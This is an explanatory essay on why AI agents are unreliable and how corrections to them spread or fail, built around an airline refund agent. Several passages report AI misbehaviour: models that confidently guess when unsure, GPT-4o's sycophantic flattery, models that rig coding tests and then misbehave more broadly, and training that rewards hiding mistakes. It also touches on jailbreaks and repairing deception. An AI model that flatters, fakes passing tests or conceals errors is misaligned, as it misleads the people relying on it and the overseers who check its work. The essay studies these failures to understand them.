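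Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence threshold *t*, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is *p* then expects this score if it answers:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model does best by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and declining otherwise. The table shows the two models' scores at different thresholds.

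| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that admits ignorance | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −200 |

The airline can set the threshold based on its own costs. Suppose that, compared with passing the request to staff, a wrong refund loses three times as much as a correct one saves. The agent should then issue a refund only when it is at least 75% sure the refund is correct.

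Better benchmarks may not be enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that developers also train models on ratings from people, who often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones. Using another language model as the judge makes this worse. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents Kalai and colleagues' account alongside a 2024 proof that no language model can be right on every possible input. The proof doesn't rule out a model recognising many of its own errors, and the same paper cites evidence that larger models judge their own answers to multiple-choice questions reasonably well.

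### How often current models state falsehoods

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, already uses a penalty of 1. It consists of difficult factual questions, and a model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. When it came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In the latest version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54.

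The table breaks down the results for four models from 2026. The results for the first three come from an earlier version of the same page, with hallucination rates as reported by the newsletter karozieminski. Some shares are calculated from the published scores and rates. The last column shows the score with 3 points deducted for each wrong answer instead of 1.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
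|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 33 | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 26 | −13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly of the first three, but it guessed at almost all the rest, so it had the lowest score. With the higher penalty, all three would have scored better by answering nothing. These are hard questions, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the models are wrong in ordinary use.

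The newer Claude Fable 5.1 answers far more of these questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.7, but it also declines much less often, so it gives about as many wrong answers. The comparison is rough because Fable 5.1's score changed from 43 to 46 between two versions of the page.

Anthropic's own reports on its models also show that false statements don't fall steadily as models improve. Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. But Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. By contrast, Claude Mythos Preview often declined to answer. According to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, it answered "Unsure" to 55% of a set of obscure questions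 in 12 languages and got 12% wrong.

Knowing when to decline is partly separate from knowing the answer. One version of the Artificial Analysis page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, as having the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model that small knows few of the answers, but it rarely made up an answer.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A customer is owed $200. One agent always pays $150, while another pays $150 half the time and $250 the other half. Each payment is $50 out, so the average squared error is 2,500 for both. The first agent's error is all bias, a systematic error that repeats. The second agent's error is all variance, because its payments average exactly $200 but scatter around it. In general,

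error = bias² + variance

The two agents need different fixes. Averaging many answers from the second agent gives the right refund, but the first agent will be wrong however often the airline asks.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this formula to multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety tests. They asked each model every question at least 30 times and calculated the share of its error that came from variance, which they call error-incoherence. This share rose with the length of the model's reasoning on every task and for every leading model they tested. Even among attempts at the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning had more random errors, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

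In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The random share of the error fell with size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest, though noisily, because larger models reduced systematic error (bias) faster than random error (variance). Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

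Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) object to the measure in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. For multiple-choice questions, it is roughly the number of attempts that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that are wrong. If a model is right eight times out of nine, its one wrong answer is also the only one that differs from its most common answer, so it gets the maximum score of 1. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once, it scores 0.125. The measure can therefore rise just because a model gets more questions right. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the hardest questions with four other measures, such as how often two attempts disagree. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of the three families they checked.

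Both results can be true. Larger models change their answers less often, which is what an airline would notice, but the errors they still make are more likely to be slips that a second attempt would fix. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini at science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. Averaging suits a decision the agent can reconsider, such as the size of a refund. It is much harder to use over a long series of actions, because many of them can't be undone.

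Random errors also don't always show up as a mix of successes and failures. Suppose an agent attempts a task nine times, giving one wrong answer five times and a different wrong answer four times. Under the Princeton group's formula, it is perfectly consistent because it fails every time, but on Hägele and colleagues' measure, about 44% of its error is random. METR found that repeated runs of a task usually ended the same way, but runs that all failed may have failed for different reasons.

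The forecast of accident-like failures holds only if the training score measures what people want. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and warn that, with a badly chosen score, bias would become the main source of error as models improve. If the airline scored its agent by customer satisfaction, the agent would probably learn to overpay. More training would make it overpay more regularly, and averaging its answers wouldn't help.

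### Training for consistency directly

Developers can also train for consistency directly. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) shows an agent the same task through different versions of its tools and penalizes it when its choice of equivalent actions changes. The penalty is separate from the reward for solving the task, so the agent can't make up for wrong actions by being consistent. Otherwise, a refund agent could score well by refusing every request. The paper reports that agents trained this way cope better with changed tools. The strongest models may benefit least, since Rabanser and colleagues found that agents already score close to the maximum when data formats change.

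Training can improve calibration in a similar way. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence with each answer and subtracted the squared gap between the confidence and the result from its reward. If a model has a 25% chance of being right, it loses 0.61 points on average by claiming 90% confidence but only 0.19 by claiming 25%, so it earns the most reward by stating its confidence accurately. The researchers reported much better calibration with no loss of accuracy. Each user can then decide how much confidence is enough, whereas a penalty for wrong answers requires someone to choose that threshold in advance.

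*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that developers can make separate training runs produce models that behave alike, but that there is a trade-off with how much practice the models need. It also raises the question of when to keep the variety between runs, because many tasks have more than one good solution.

Keeping some ordinary examples in the training data takes fewer resources. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on economics answers with a political slant, then asked the models the same question 20 times. Their answers contradicted each other more often than the original model's did. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples made the models as consistent as the original again, and their accuracy on school mathematics didn't change. The team ran only a few such trials.

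Some of the variety that reinforcement learning removes may be recoverable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) had a model without this training solve 120 AIME problems, but replaced a few of its words with those a trained model would have chosen. With the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3, this method solved 19.0% of the problems at the fewest attempts and 67.5% at the most. The trained model solved 19.8% and 61.4%. The few replaced words accounted for nearly all the gain in consistency, and the untrained model kept more of its variety.

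Whether a model admits its failures can vary from one training run to the next, but this variation can also be reduced. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* added a penalty, applied only to failed attempts, that kept the model close to an earlier version of itself. Admissions of failure then varied much less between runs. Models with 1.5 billion weights became worse at the task, while those with 7 billion became slightly better. The harm to performance may therefore shrink as models grow, but two sizes, both far smaller than the systems companies now use, are too few to tell.

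## What happens when a single mistake is corrected

Suppose the refund agent tells a grieving customer that he can fly first and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, as Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt. The airline requires customers to apply before they travel. A supervisor would tell a human clerk this once and expect the clerk to remember it. With an AI agent, somebody has to decide where to put the correction, because the agent's replies depend on its weights, any notes it can look up, and the conversation so far.

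The correction can go to five places.

| Where the correction goes | How long it lasts | Whether it reaches similar cases | What else it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remark in the conversation | Until the conversation ends, or the scaffold shortens its record | Often, within that conversation | Nothing outside it |
| A note in stored memory | Until someone deletes it | Only when the agent finds the note and applies it | Cases the note doesn't fit, or no longer fits |
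| An edit to the weights | As long as those weights stay in use | Often not, even when the new fact implies others | Facts that the model represents in a similar way |
| Fine-tuning | As long as those weights stay in use | Yes, sometimes far too widely | Older skills and general conduct |
| The next model's training | As long as the developer keeps the lesson in its training data | Depends on how many varied examples the developer adds | Everything, since the model is new |

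### Telling the agent it is wrong

Each time the agent replies, the scaffold feeds the conversation back into the model. If the customer objects that the website says otherwise, his objection becomes part of the input to every later reply, so the agent can take account of it without any change to its weights. A model can learn a lot this way. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described writing an essay with a model, passage by passage. Its early suggestions were all bad, but they became good after he rewrote a whole paragraph and showed it the result. The model lost that understanding of his taste when the session ended.

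A model can lose a correction partway through a long conversation. It can take in only so much text at once, so many of the programs that run models replace the older part of the conversation with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for it.

Someone also has to notice the mistake before pointing it out. People would have much less work to do if the agent could check its own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined how well models did this on reasoning problems without outside help. The models struggled to correct themselves, and sometimes did worse after reviewing their answers.

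A little arithmetic explains how a review can do harm. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its answers right. On review it repairs a share *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Its new accuracy is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 answers right and then reviews them all. If it fixes 30% of its errors and spoils 10% of its correct answers, it gains six, loses eight, and ends with 78. The review raises accuracy only if the share of errors fixed (*f*) is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the share of correct answers spoiled (*s*), where *a* is the model's initial accuracy. That ratio is 4 at 80% accuracy and about 32 at 97%. A more accurate model therefore has to be much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones for a review to improve its accuracy.

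Researchers disagree about how general the failure is. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that models can correct themselves, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot", in which a model leaves an error in its own text that it would correct in someone else's. Models that reason at length before answering have appeared since 2023, and Patel noted that two of them, o3 and Gemini 2.5, abandoned unproductive lines of reasoning. Developers train these models on problems with checkable answers, which may teach them to check their own work on such problems but gives less reason to expect them to catch a misread fare rule.

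Outside feedback does not spoil correct answers if it comes only when an answer is wrong. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that more than 50 professionals helped write, tests this kind of feedback. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments from one job. In one task, an agent maintains the design of a computer chip. It first lists which bug fixes affect the chip, and later it needs that list to repair the design and write warnings for customers. An assignment has about 27 criteria on average, and the agent must meet all of them to reach the next assignment.

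The team ran 17 combinations of model and scaffold through the benchmark twice. In one run, each agent had a single attempt per assignment. In the other, an agent that failed was told which broad category of criteria it had failed and could try once more. Sixteen of the 17 did better with the second attempt, by a median of 5.33 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 went from passing 42.17% of assignments to 47.67%, the best result, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 27.00% to 40.17%. The remaining combination did worse by 1.33 points. A second attempt can't turn a pass into a failure, so that drop must come from chance or from something the agent carried over between tasks. Gains of a point or two elsewhere could also be chance. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of another try.

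### Leaving a note

The airline could add one line on bereavement discounts to the instructions sent to the agent with every request. It could also let the agent keep its own notes and look up those that seem relevant. Either way, the correction remains after the conversation ends, and its wording stays the same, while a clerk's memory of a correction fades.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how much agents gain from such records. In one of its six kinds of task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher the fewer it uses. An agent that remembers the database's quirks needs fewer searches on later questions. Halfway through, the benchmark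 renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent learned is now false.

The researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated record and once starting fresh on every question, and calculated

gain = (score with record − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 when it starts fresh and 55 with its record has a gain of 25%, because the 15 points it added are a quarter of the 60 it lacked. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 able to see its complete history, had a gain of 25.4%. The table compares five ways of keeping a record, all using GPT-5.4.

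| How the system keeps its record | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| The complete history, unedited | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which shortens its history as it grows | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| A notepad that the model rewrites at each turn | 7.8% | $14.3 |

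Asawa and colleagues conclude that the complete history beats systems built to manage memory. But Mem0, one of those systems, had the same gain, and the margins of error are wide (9.1 points for the complete history and 5.9 for Mem0). It is safer to conclude that the elaborate memory systems gave no detectable advantage.

Agents often held on to wrong beliefs they had formed early, even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Others kept little of what they had learned when circumstances changed, and had to relearn what still applied. A refund agent that keeps notes could fail in the same ways. If it had once recorded that bereaved customers have 90 days to apply, that note might still shape its answers after the airline had added the correct one.

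In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026), Qin, Deng and colleagues tested whether agents that keep their records end up with better work. They gave five agents short series of related machine learning problems, with 30 minutes for each, and compared agents that kept their conversation and files from earlier problems with copies that started afresh. A quarter of the way through the time, the agents with records led by an average of 24.0 points out of 100. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead.

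Much of the early lead came from a quicker start, because an agent scored zero until it submitted something that worked. Kimi K3, an open model, submitted its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner with its record than without. Most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. When the researchers repeated GPT-5.6 Sol's runs three times, its efficiency gains varied by up to 7.14 points, against an average gain of 6.1, so the smaller gains could partly be noise. Qin and colleagues also gave agents relevant lessons from earlier problems, shuffled lessons or none. The relevant lessons changed how the agents began and searched but didn't reliably improve the final result.

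### Editing a fact

Knowledge editing is meant to change one fact in a model's weights and leave the rest alone. In a common approach, researchers find the weights that most affect the model's answer to a question and alter those. The airline's developer might use it to change the model's answer about when a bereaved customer must apply from "within 90 days" to "before travel".

A clerk who learned the new rule would also know what to tell a woman who flies tonight and plans to apply next week. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues argued that editing one fact in a language model requires updating related facts, and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test whether editing methods do this. The leading methods of the time often failed to update the related facts.

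Edits can also change things they shouldn't. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes this mainly to correlations inside the model. Facts with similar internal representations tend to change together, even if they are logically unrelated. An edit to the bereavement rule could therefore alter the rule for medical emergencies and still not correct the answer given to the woman flying tonight.

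*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026), the most recent successor to Cohen's test, extracts rules that connect facts and uses a language model to turn them into questions that take several steps. After an edit to a fact about the actress Valerie Hobson's marriage, for instance, the model might be asked for her husband's nationality. This method produces far more questions than people could write by hand, but some of the rules are only tendencies. Spouses typically share a citizenship, for example, but a model that doesn't infer a husband's nationality from his wife's hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

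*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. It reports that models such as Llama 2 usually repeated a new fact correctly, but did much worse when a question required them to reason from it. The same happened when researchers stated the fact in the conversation instead of editing the weights. Weak reasoning is therefore part of the problem, and stronger models would probably do better with a stated fact. For a rule like the airline's, a note in the conversation is easier to write than an edit to the weights, and easier to withdraw when the rule changes.

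### Fine-tuning, and why networks forget

Fine-tuning on examples of correct replies is the more common way to change a model's weights. The model may lose an ability it already had, because the same weights serve many purposes.

A network with only two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it handles requests for bereavement discounts by adding *w*₁ if the customer is bereaved and *w*₂ if the customer has already flown. A total of 1 means grant and 0 means refuse. At the start *w*₁ is 1 and *w*₂ is 0, so the network grants the discount to every bereaved customer, mistakenly including those who have already flown. The airline trains it on one such mistake. Both weights contributed to the wrong total, so training lowers them equally, until *w*₁ is 0.5 and *w*₂ is −0.5. A bereaved customer who has flown now correctly gets 0. But a bereaved customer who hasn't flown now gets 0.5 instead of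 1, although the training included no case like hers.

Setting *w*₁ to 1 and *w*₂ to −1 handles both customers. Training on the mistake alone doesn't find these values, because that example doesn't penalize damage to the old case. Training does find them if the airline mixes the old case in with the new one.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a neural network can lose what it has learned when it is taught something new, an effect called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. They taught a small network the addition facts that involve the number one, such as 1 + 4 and 7 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they taught it the facts that involve two. The network learned these easily, but almost at once it began getting the first set wrong. Children learn their sums in much the same order without losing the earlier ones.

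*Continual Learning Exam* lists the main remedies, which follow from the mechanism. Developers can replay old examples alongside the new, as in the two-weight network. They can penalize changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or add new weights for each new task. More recent methods keep the pre-trained model fixed and train only a small set of additional weights, which protects the old skills better but limits how much the model can learn.

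### Lessons that spread too far

Training can make a model forget old skills, and it can also make the model apply a new lesson where nobody wanted it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its replies pleased users at the expense of good advice. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

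The Decoder reports that the company had given too much weight to immediate thumbs-up ratings from users. Each rating is a small correction from which the developer learns that somebody liked a reply, but not why. A user might give one because the advice was sound or because it was flattering, and training strengthens whatever the popular replies have in common. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that the fault was common across the industry and had no easy fix.

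Narrow training can also make a model's conduct worse across a broad range of subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure computer code. The resulting models gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power and society.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) surveys the experiments that followed. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports had the same effect as training on insecure code, and the effect appeared in models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. A single, very small set of added weights was enough to cause it. The models could still refuse plainly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only for refusals might miss the problem. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*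 that some questions drew much worse answers than others, and that the models' internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could partly predict which ones would.

Developers would rarely train a model on insecure code deliberately, but they do train models on coding tasks with automatic tests, and a model can sometimes pass by rigging the tests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks in this way also began to misbehave in other ways. An airline that scored its agent by the number of cases it closed could run a similar risk if the agent learned to close cases without settling them. The airline might lose money on the unsettled cases, and the agent might also behave worse elsewhere.

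### What limits the spread

Several remedies have worked, at least in tests. One is to undo the update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This works only if the developer notices the fault, and it discards whatever the update had improved. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company would also change its core training methods and the model's standing instructions.

More training can also reverse the damage. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) linked emergent misalignment to a "misaligned persona", a pattern of activity inside the model. It found that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the misalignment, even when the data had nothing to do with good conduct. The pattern also helped identify misaligned models, sometimes before the problem showed in their answers. Developers could check for it after each correction as an early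 warning.

In a third remedy, inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "pass the tests by any means". The model then learns to cheat when asked, and develops less of a habit of cheating unasked. Anthropic cites independent studies in which the method prevented emergent misalignment and reduced reward hacking (getting a high score in a way nobody intended). Anthropic also says that developers can't predict well which instruction will work best, and that longer training weakened the protection in some cases.

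Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule of the narrow training, hoping to find a version of the model that learned the narrow lesson equally well without the broad harm, but they found no strong examples.

The spread of training effects to new situations can also help developers. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reinforcement learning to train a model on mostly standard material, with a small share of examples that rewarded good conduct. In situations it had not practised, the model behaved better than models that had the same amount of training without those examples. OpenAI ran the experiment on its own models with its own measures, so outside confirmation would be useful.

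Developers also use such examples to get a correction into the next model, which is the slowest of the five routes. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's description of how it updates GPT-4o, which had received five major updates by then. For each update, OpenAI starts from a pre-trained model and fine-tunes it on a broad set of ideal replies. A fix that exists only in the last version's weights doesn't carry over, so the developer has to train it in again each time. A single complaint about bereavement fares may never reach the training data. If it does, it will be one example among a great many, and any of the model's other habits may change at the same time.

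### Learning on the job

These limits are central to Patel's argument that models don't learn the way employees do. He spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and choose clips from his podcast, and rated them 5 out of 10. His human editors became extremely good because they noticed many small things about what he and his audience liked. Writing better instructions for the models improved them far less.

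Patel compared correcting an AI model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student learns the instrument this way, however good the notes become. Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, models would take over less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

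Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of this but not with Patel's view that reinforcement learning differs in kind from human learning. He thought people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which a model could also do. He thought models lag behind people in two measurable ways, though they were improving at both. They are worse at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for a favourable judgement, and they learn less from each example. He also thought ordinary fine-tuning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet made it easy to use.

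A co-author of *AI 2027* replied that the only serious disagreement was over dates. He gave even odds by the end of 2028, because he expects AI systems to speed up AI research, including research on this problem. In the *AI 2027* scenario, developers fine-tune a model on data from its work every week, and later every day. This would get corrections into the weights much faster, but it would also create more chances for forgetting and for corrections to spread where they shouldn't, unless developers check each new version as carefully as they now check a release.

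By December 2025, Patel expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought human-level learning would take another five to ten years, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less sceptical about many of his points.

The 2026 benchmarks are only partly relevant here, because their agents kept fixed weights and learned only from histories and notes. Asawa and colleagues left out methods that adjust a model during use, and invited others to test them. The results fit Patel's saxophone class fairly well, since records help agents start sooner but don't dependably produce better work. But the saxophone is an extreme case, because so little of playing it can be put into words. An airline's fare rules are already written down, so a good note may be all the refund agent needs.

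*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to Patel's example of an employee who grows into a job, since agents keep what they have learned through all 120 tasks. With feedback and a second try, the best agent completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. That figure measures difficulty more than learning. The team didn't run the same agents with their memories wiped between tasks, which it says would be needed to show how much the memories contributed. An assignment also fails if it misses a single criterion, and the AI grader disagreed with human judges on about 3% of criteria.

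### The agent and the clerk compared

A clerk who learns a rule usually applies it to the next similar case, but an agent's developer has to arrange the learning and the application separately. An edit tends to affect too few cases, and fine-tuning far too many. A clerk avoids both errors mostly by understanding why the airline has the rule. If the airline accepts late claims from soldiers on active service, a clerk who knows that the deadline exists to prevent fraud can see why, but an agent working from a one-line note may refuse the soldier's claim.

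People who understand the goal can also resist bad corrections. A clerk still knows that the airline didn't hire him to give money away, even when customers praise his generosity. In GPT-4o's training, users' ratings helped define a good reply, so the model had nothing besides the score from which to learn that users' approval was only a rough sign of good advice.

The agent has no job to lose, either. During training, a low grade affects it somewhat as an angry customer or a supervisor affects a clerk, by making the same behaviour less likely. Once the weights are fixed, a mistake no longer has this effect on the agent, and the airline bears the consequences. The agent has no reason to hide mistakes out of fear, as a clerk might, but training can still teach it to hide them if doing so earns high grades.

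The agent's great advantage is that one fix can reach every copy. An airline with 200 clerks may have to pay for the same mistake many times before all of them learn to avoid it, but it can update the notes or weights of 200 copies of an agent in an afternoon. Patel expects this advantage to grow much larger if continual learning arrives, because copies in different jobs could pool what each had learned.

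A bad correction can spread to every copy of an AI system as fast as a good one. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the sycophantic update, and no training course has changed how so many human advisers behave in a few days. But OpenAI could also restore the earlier version, which no employer can do with its staff. An airline can give a correction to a few copies of its system first, compare them with the rest on ordinary requests, and keep the old weights until it has seen the results.

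## Whether repeated repair makes AI systems reliable

When a correction fails to spread, or spreads too far, developers can retest the model and correct it again. They do this before each release and from one generation of models to the next. If each round leaves fewer faults than the last, repeated correction could make systems reliable, even if no single correction works as well as it would on a clerk.

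### Fifty published faults, retested

The best evidence that faults do go away comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), by Queen and Zou of Stanford. They took 50 widely cited findings about large language models (LLMs) and repeated each test on 20 models, which eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the results by release date and compared the line's value at the end of September 2026 with the effect in the original paper. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of that effect remained.

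| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, missing a fact in the middle of a long text, inventing citations, dropping a right answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Failing to infer "B is A" from "A is B", social bias, inventing names of software packages, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly faults of preference and judgement |
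| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring its own text when judging, praising whatever the user prefers, producing poor random numbers |

Invented citations are the most encouraging case. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, those models rarely invented a citation, though some other models still invented them.

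According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in Nature, faults in AI models took an average of about 16 months to fade after researchers published findings on them. The time varied widely. Models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematics about six weeks after researchers described the habit, while a tendency to describe Black women disproportionately often as resilient lasted more than three years.

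The study has not been peer reviewed. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, notes that Queen and Zou posted it online themselves on 2 November, and thinks the results would have become outdated during months of review.

A finding can also count as "expired" while the fault is still serious. A model that invented 11% of its citations would have only a fifth of the original fault, so the finding would count as expired, but the model would still be unreliable. Some of the fading may not come from repair, because people cite dramatic results more often, and those results tend to shrink when somebody repeats the test, even if nothing else has changed.

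Companies may also have fixed these faults because they were well known. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, says in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". A widely cited paper makes a fault easy to observe, and often supplies prompts that a company can use for training or for testing before release. If this explains most of the fading, the 50 findings are weak evidence about faults that nobody has written up. Comparing them with obscure faults of the same age would settle the question, but the study covers only well-known ones.

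Fame can't fully explain which faults were repaired, because 11 equally famous ones persisted or grew. Those mostly concern preferences, which are harder to mark right or wrong than a count of letters. General progress probably explains some of the repairs. A model that works through a word letter by letter will count the r's in "strawberry" correctly without special training on that question. But both targeted training and general progress can leave similar faults unrepaired. Models that now count letters properly still miscount objects in pictures, a common error on Google DeepMind's test of easy questions, Humanity's First Exam.

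A fault can also become rarer in new models while its total effects increase. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, found a sharp rise in references to works that don't exist, and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 in 2025 alone. This may be partly because people still use older models, as the medical AI researcher Maxim Topaz suggested to Nature. Growth in use also matters. If models invent references a tenth as often but write 20 times as many references, the number of invented ones doubles.

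### Aiming repair at a chosen fault

Queen and Zou saw faults fade but did not know what the companies had done about each one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran the repairs themselves. They chose ten alignment failures, or ways a model behaves against its developers' or users' wishes. These included sycophancy, deception under pressure, hallucination, and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.

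For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method to repair it and tried the method on a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. The agents then read one another's results and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours. The score was the share of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect one that the method closed.

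All ten failures became less common. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for methods that human researchers proposed. The comparison favours the agents because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 researchers each had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already used a similar automated agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks.

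These repairs are real improvements, but they leave the models a long way from reliable. In single runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The repairs also seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. After each repair, the researchers tested the model on simple, checkable instructions, such as a length limit. Scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers' safeguard lets such losses through because it reliably catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all ten are. A refund agent that flatters customers less but ignores one more instruction in ten isn't clearly more dependable.

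A trial closer to commercial practice used Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet had raised the early version's score on a set of simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The best method needed only about 2,400 training examples.

Chen and colleagues say that an agent has nothing to improve against when a fault has no benchmark, as with faults that are new or too rare to have attracted attention. When they gave agents only one benchmark per fault, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. They also didn't check whether the repairs would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which most commercial models go through.

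### How engineers make machines reliable

Engineers had a name for repeated repair long before anyone applied it to language models. Reliability growth is the improvement that comes from running a machine until it fails, finding the cause, fixing it and running the machine again. In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted failures of several kinds of equipment, including jet engines and aircraft generators, against the hours they had run. On logarithmic scales the points fell close to straight lines, so that

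C = K × T^−α

where T is the total running time so far, C is the number of failures so far divided by T, K is a constant, and α measures how quickly the equipment improves. Engineers usually find an α between about 0.2 and 0.6, with the higher values where a team tracks down the cause of every failure.

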